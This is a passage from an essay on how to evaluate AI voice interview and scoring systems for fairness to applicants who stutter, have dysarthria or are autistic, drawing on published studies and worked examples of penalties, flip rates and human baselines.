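Cloned voices are cheap and spare disabled people hours of recording, but they can give a poor estimate of how often speech recognition software fails. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) compared speech recognition errors on 507 Turkish sentences recorded by volunteers with errors on synthetic versions of the same sentences. They then calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate the true error rate as well as the synthetic versions did.

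With a stock voice, the 507 synthetic clips were as useful as about nine real recordings. The best version, which cloned each speaker and added the sound of the original microphone and room, was as useful as 122 real recordings when tested with six speech recognition models, and 70 when tested with 19.

Clones that closely resemble the speaker can still be a bad test of transcription software. The closest clones were so easy to transcribe that the average word error rate was 10.2 percentage points too low, and all 507 together were about as useful as three real recordings for estimating that rate. However, they gave the best indication of which sentences the software would transcribe poorly.

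This study used ordinary readers, and disordered speech is probably harder to imitate. In *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025), a speech-language pathologist judged 15 cloned and five real sets of recordings, and mistook six of the cloned sets for real. This result is encouraging, but a clone can convince a clinician without causing the same transcription errors as the real voice. Clone quality may also vary with the severity of the dysarthria, and *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025) proposes ways to measure this.

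Synthetic voices are useful for searching hundreds of questions for possible problems, but the published figures should come from real recordings. Testers should also avoid comparing real stuttered speech with synthetic fluent speech, because the synthetic speech may be unusually easy to transcribe, which would exaggerate the gap.

### Splitting the penalty

Suppose an answer scores 4.0 out of 5 in typical delivery and 2.9 in atypical delivery. To find out what caused the 1.1-point gap, the tester corrects the transcript of the atypical recording by hand and gives the corrected transcript to the same scorer.

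| Version of the answer | Score | Points lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical delivery | 4.0 | | |
| Atypical delivery, corrected transcript | 3.7 | 0.3 | Scoring |
| Atypical delivery, machine transcript | 2.9 | 0.8 | Recognition |

Here, better speech recognition could recover 0.8 points, while changing only the rubric would leave most of the penalty in place. In the tax preparer's interview, changing the rubric would help more than better speech recognition, because he lost most of his points on clarity and concision.

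The corrected transcript should include every repetition and filler. If the tester removes them, the scorer never receives the features that might have lowered the speaker's score. A second, tidied version is also worth scoring because it shows how much of the 0.3 comes from the repetitions. The typical recording needs a corrected transcript too, or the software's errors on fluent speech will distort the comparison.

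Some newer models process the audio directly and produce no transcript. A tester can still give such a model an accurate transcript instead of the recording, but the difference in scores will combine the effect of misheard words with any effect of the voice itself.

This split is a proposal. Allbert and colleagues made a related comparison of five combinations of speech recognition, LLM and synthetic voice that micro1 had used in real interviews. Their figures cast doubt on their conclusion that speech recognition had the largest effect on quality, with Google's software ahead of Whisper. Two of the combinations differed only in the speech recognition software, and in those Whisper scored slightly higher than Google for both conversation (8.35 against 8.32 out of 10) and technical quality (8.37 against 8.27). Google's overall lead may come from GPT-4.1, which they never paired with Whisper.

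The researchers also removed filler words and corrected the grammar in the transcripts before analysing them. That is reasonable for comparing software, but a disability evaluation that did the same would delete much of what it needs to measure.

### Reporting who loses, and how often

An average penalty doesn't show how many decisions the penalty changes. If the pass mark is 3.5, losing 0.3 points makes no difference to someone who would have scored 4.5, but it means rejection for someone who would have scored 3.6. The evaluation should therefore report the share of decisions that change because of the penalty.

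Suppose 50 people who stutter each record an answer, and fluent speakers record the same words. In 14 of the 50 pairs, the fluent version passes and the stuttered version fails, and in two pairs the reverse happens. The flip rate against people who stutter is therefore 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 42%. If delivery made no difference, flips would be equally likely in both directions, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would happen in about one in 240 tests.

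Pairing the recordings reduces the small-sample problem that weakens selection-rate audits, because each answer has its own comparison. But 50 pairs still give a wide confidence interval, which the tester should publish. Scoring each recording several times would show how many flips come only from the LLM's inconsistency.

Evaluations should report results separately for each condition and severity level. Speech recognition errors rise so steeply with severity that a single figure for "dysarthria" would mostly reflect how severe the volunteers' dysarthria was. Testers should also record speech features such as pause length, since people with the same diagnosis can speak very differently.

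### Testing the conversation

Disabled participants need to take complete interviews with the agentic assessor, because recordings can't show how it treats someone during one. Testers need to count how often the agent interrupts, times out, asks for a repeat or ends early, and how many of the planned topics it covers. Tests of this kind have been run on software that detects when a speaker has finished, and making it wait longer removed most interruptions of people who stutter.

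Figures from real interviews are much cruder. In the PSG experiment, the voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. An evaluation would need to check whether the technical failures were spread evenly or happened mostly to people whose speech the software couldn't recognise.

Another proposal is a simple test of how errors spread. The tester gives the agent two versions of the same early answer, one with a transcription error and one without, and compares the questions it asks next. Repeating this over several hundred answers would show how often a misheard word leads to an easier question.

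*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) had people talk to a speech model in their own voice, then through software that changed the voice's accent or gender. A vendor's engineers might learn something by trying this, but changing a voice doesn't reproduce a speech block or the stress of being cut off.

#### Who should judge the conversation

An LLM can rate thousands of conversations cheaply, but its ratings need checking. Allbert and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the quality of micro1's interviews, and most of its ratings correlated below 0.11 with candidates' satisfaction. Candidates might be unhappy for reasons unrelated to the questions, but a vendor can't assume that a high LLM rating means the interview went well for the candidate.

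LLM judges may also miss unfair treatment. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked people to pick the most and least helpful answers, the differences between accents were clear. An LLM doing a similar task also ranked Eastern European accents near the bottom, but the differences it found were not statistically significant.

In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026), two LLM judges rated responses to neurodivergent users on six measures. They agreed reliably only on whether a response encouraged the user to hide their traits and how well it acknowledged their situation. The other four measures included whether a response was patronising or stereotyped the user. People, including some with the disability in question, should therefore judge at least a sample of the conversations.

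### Accommodation, privacy and handover

Testers can pose as applicants and make ordinary requests, such as more time, written questions or a human interviewer. They should record whether the agent grants the request or passes it on, how long the employer takes to respond, and whether the conversation continues normally. They should also make a request in only one of two otherwise identical interviews, to check whether asking for help lowers the score.

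The agent may need precise instructions to accommodate an applicant. Gupta and Buryi told models from OpenAI and Anthropic that a user was neurodivergent, and this barely changed how much the models encouraged the user to act more "normal". Adding explicit instructions reduced that encouragement by 36% for one model and 44% for the other. An interview agent might likewise change little when told "candidate is autistic" but follow the instruction "ask one question at a time and allow ten seconds of silence". The specific instruction also reveals less about the applicant.

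The evaluation should test privacy separately by having a tester mention a disability during the interview and then search for it in the transcript, the recruiter's report and the ranking data. Zhao and Wei found that none of the 40 works in their review had directly evaluated privacy, so there is little existing practice to copy.

Human review helps only if the reviewer has good information. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), people rated speakers more negatively when the subtitles contained errors, whether or not the speaker had a standard American accent. A manager who reads a bad transcript could therefore repeat the software's mistake while believing she has checked it. The evaluation should ask reviewers to judge the same answers with machine transcripts and with corrected ones. It should also record how often reviewers play the audio, since few recruiters on micro1's platform opened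 the link to the recording.

Employers can offer accommodations before anyone requests them, as Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić recommend, so that fewer people have to ask for help. In *Access to employment*, a study of hiring in the UK, autistic and other neurodivergent adults described the risk of discrimination if they disclosed a diagnosis, and participants suggested that employers publish a list of available adjustments.

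A choice of interviewer would also help. PSG let applicants choose between a human and the AI in about 13,400 applications, and they chose the AI in 78% of them. If other employers had similar results, they could offer everyone a human interviewer without asking for a reason, and expect only a minority to accept.

### Evidence that each feature matters

A vendor may be able to show that its overall score is useful. Avery and colleagues tracked applicants for American technology jobs and found that AI interview scores predicted their employment and seniority a year later at least twice as well as human scores did. In one of Aka and colleagues' experiments, recruiters who saw the AI interview report chose candidates who passed the final interview 46% of the time, against 29% for recruiters who saw only CVs and CV scores. The hiring managers who ran the final interviews didn't know which recruiters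 had seen the reports.

These results don't justify every feature in the score. To justify a feature such as concision, an employer would need to remove it and check whether the remaining features predict performance less accurately. If they predict it just as well, the feature adds risk for disabled applicants without improving the prediction. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a commercial automated interviewer.

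The choice of outcome also matters. If employers in general reject people who stutter, a score that penalises stuttering will predict their careers quite accurately. The same is true if the outcome is a final interview with a manager who dislikes long pauses. Measures of work done after hiring are better, provided disabled employees have the accommodations they need. In a later version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after human ones.

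### Monitoring and appeal

A fairness result can go out of date whenever the vendor changes a component. Zara's design lets engineers replace the speech recognition, the LLM or the voice without altering the others. An employer should require the vendor to keep a fixed set of recordings and score them again after every change. The vendor must keep that set out of its training data, or the results will overstate how well the system serves new applicants.

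Monitoring should include people who drop out before completing the assessment. About 75% of those invited to micro1's AI interview did not complete it. Aka and colleagues found that CV quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Most of the reasons are therefore unknown, and disability could be among them.

The interview format may deter applicants more than the AI does. Avery and colleagues found that requiring a one-way recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, while a live online interview cut it by 20%. Applicants thought the one-way format was less fair and more competitive. An employer could ask people who drop out why they did so, in an anonymous survey that lists accessibility as a possible answer.

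An appeal should let the applicant correct the transcript and have a person listen to the recording before the job is filled. Employers should publish the number of appeals and the share that succeed. A low number of appeals doesn't show that errors are rare, because applicants can't appeal against an error they don't know about. This is also a proposal, and its value depends on employers paying people to listen to the recordings.

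### Disabled people as designers of the test

Tang and colleagues object that developers often limit disabled people to supplying data or commenting on a finished system, which leaves them little say in what data to collect or how to interpret it. They argue, from their own research on stuttering, blindness and sign language, that disabled people should help decide what counts as a correct result.

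In an interview evaluation, people who stutter could decide whether the correct transcript keeps their repetitions, what counts as an interruption, and which errors are worth appealing. Fluent testers might count a polite request to repeat an answer as good behaviour, while someone who has just fought through a block might count it as a failure because they have to do so again.

This argument is persuasive, but it rests on case studies rather than a comparison of evaluations designed with and without disabled people. Participation also takes work. Tang and colleagues warn that personalised systems often require extra effort from disabled users, so vendors should pay participants and limit what they ask of them.

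### Comparing the assessor with human interviewers

Vendors can fairly reply that human interviewers are biased too. Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017), in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, asked 214 students to judge ten-second extracts from mock auditions by 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults. The students didn't know that anyone was autistic. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the autistic adults an average of 1.46 and the others 1.76. The autistic group scored lower on video, audio alone and still images, but there was no significant gap when students read a transcript.

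Software working from an accurate transcript might be fairer to autistic applicants than a person who sees and hears them. But in *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, employers who read transcripts of complete interviews still rated autistic candidates lower than non-autistic candidates for confidence, communication, likeability and ease of working together. Adapting the questions improved employers' impressions of both groups, so an AI interviewer could use adapted questions for everyone.

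*Acknowledging a Stutter Affects the Impression One Makes in a Job Interview* (Perez, Newman and Walmer, 2025) reports a matched test of stuttering. Two actors performed scripted interviews with and without a stutter, and students rated the applicants from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.38 with a stutter and 5.71 without.

When the applicant began by saying, "Just to let you know I have a stutter", the averages were 5.08 and 5.02. About half of the change in the gap came from lower ratings for the fluent applicant, so mentioning the stutter may have helped less than the closed gap suggests. The study had only 53 student raters and no real stuttering, and earlier research on acknowledging a stutter had mixed results.

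Interviewers may also judge a candidate differently if they know about an autism diagnosis. Norris, Prosser and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews*, showed videos of 14 autistic candidates to people with interviewing experience. Those who knew the diagnosis rated the candidates' competence at 3.12 on average, compared with 1.85 among those who didn't.

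The true effect is probably much smaller. Some candidates' average ratings were as low as 0 in the group without the diagnosis and as high as 4.67 in a group with it, which can't both fit on one five-point scale. One group's scale probably ran from 0 to 4 and the other's from 1 to 5. If so, the gain in competence was about 0.3 points instead of 1.3.

Training may help as well. In *How Long Does it Last?* (May, Whelpley and colleagues, 2025), 301 people watched about half an hour of neurodiversity training that included autistic speakers. Two weeks or two months later, they watched mock interviews, knowing which candidates were autistic, and were as willing to hire the autistic candidates as the others. Untrained viewers of the same videos in an earlier study had preferred the non-autistic candidates. The new study had no untrained group, so differences between the two sets of viewers might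 explain part of the improvement.

#### Field experiments with AI interviewers

In the largest field experiment, AI interviewers did better than human ones. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 67,000 applications for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Applicants assigned to the AI received job offers 9.73% of the time, against 8.70% for those assigned to a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there a month later. In a survey, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, against 5.98% of those interviewed by people.

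Human recruiters made every hiring decision in this experiment, so it supports using AI to interview candidates but provides no evidence about using AI to score them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's caution that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment.

An average over this many applicants can also hide harm to a small group. About 1% of people stutter, according to figures Perez and colleagues cite. If 1% of the applicants assigned to the AI stuttered and none of them received an offer, the overall offer rate would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, much less than the AI's lead of about one point.

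Avery and colleagues' comparison is closer to automated assessment, because an AI tool and professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews. The tool gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. The recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day. This is good evidence that automated scoring can reduce some human biases, but race and gender don't affect an answer's timing and transcript the way a stutter or dysarthria can.

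#### What a human baseline can't excuse

Without a human baseline, an employer can't tell whether replacing its interviewers would help or hurt disabled applicants. Experienced interviewers should score the same recordings that the software scores. Suppose they give the atypical recordings 3.4 on average and the typical ones 4.0, a penalty of 0.6. The assessor in the earlier example, with a penalty of 1.1, would be worse than the interviewers. With perfect transcripts, its penalty would be 0.3, half of theirs. The employer would then know to fix the speech recognition before launch, which could make the process fairer than it was with human interviewers.

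The baseline should also include trained interviewers who know about the disability, because an employer could provide that information and training. Comparing software only with untrained strangers sets a low standard. Testers should then give the software the same information and check whether it helps. A speaker's diagnosis did not help most speech recognition models that received it.

Under the ADA, an employer owes a reasonable accommodation to an applicant who needs one, even if its AI assessor treats disabled people better than its old interviewers did. That improvement also doesn't justify a penalty the employer could easily remove, such as one caused by a short time limit. If applicants can choose a human interviewer, the employer should test that option too, because an applicant who chooses it to avoid the software's errors could lose just as many points to the interviewer's first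 impression.
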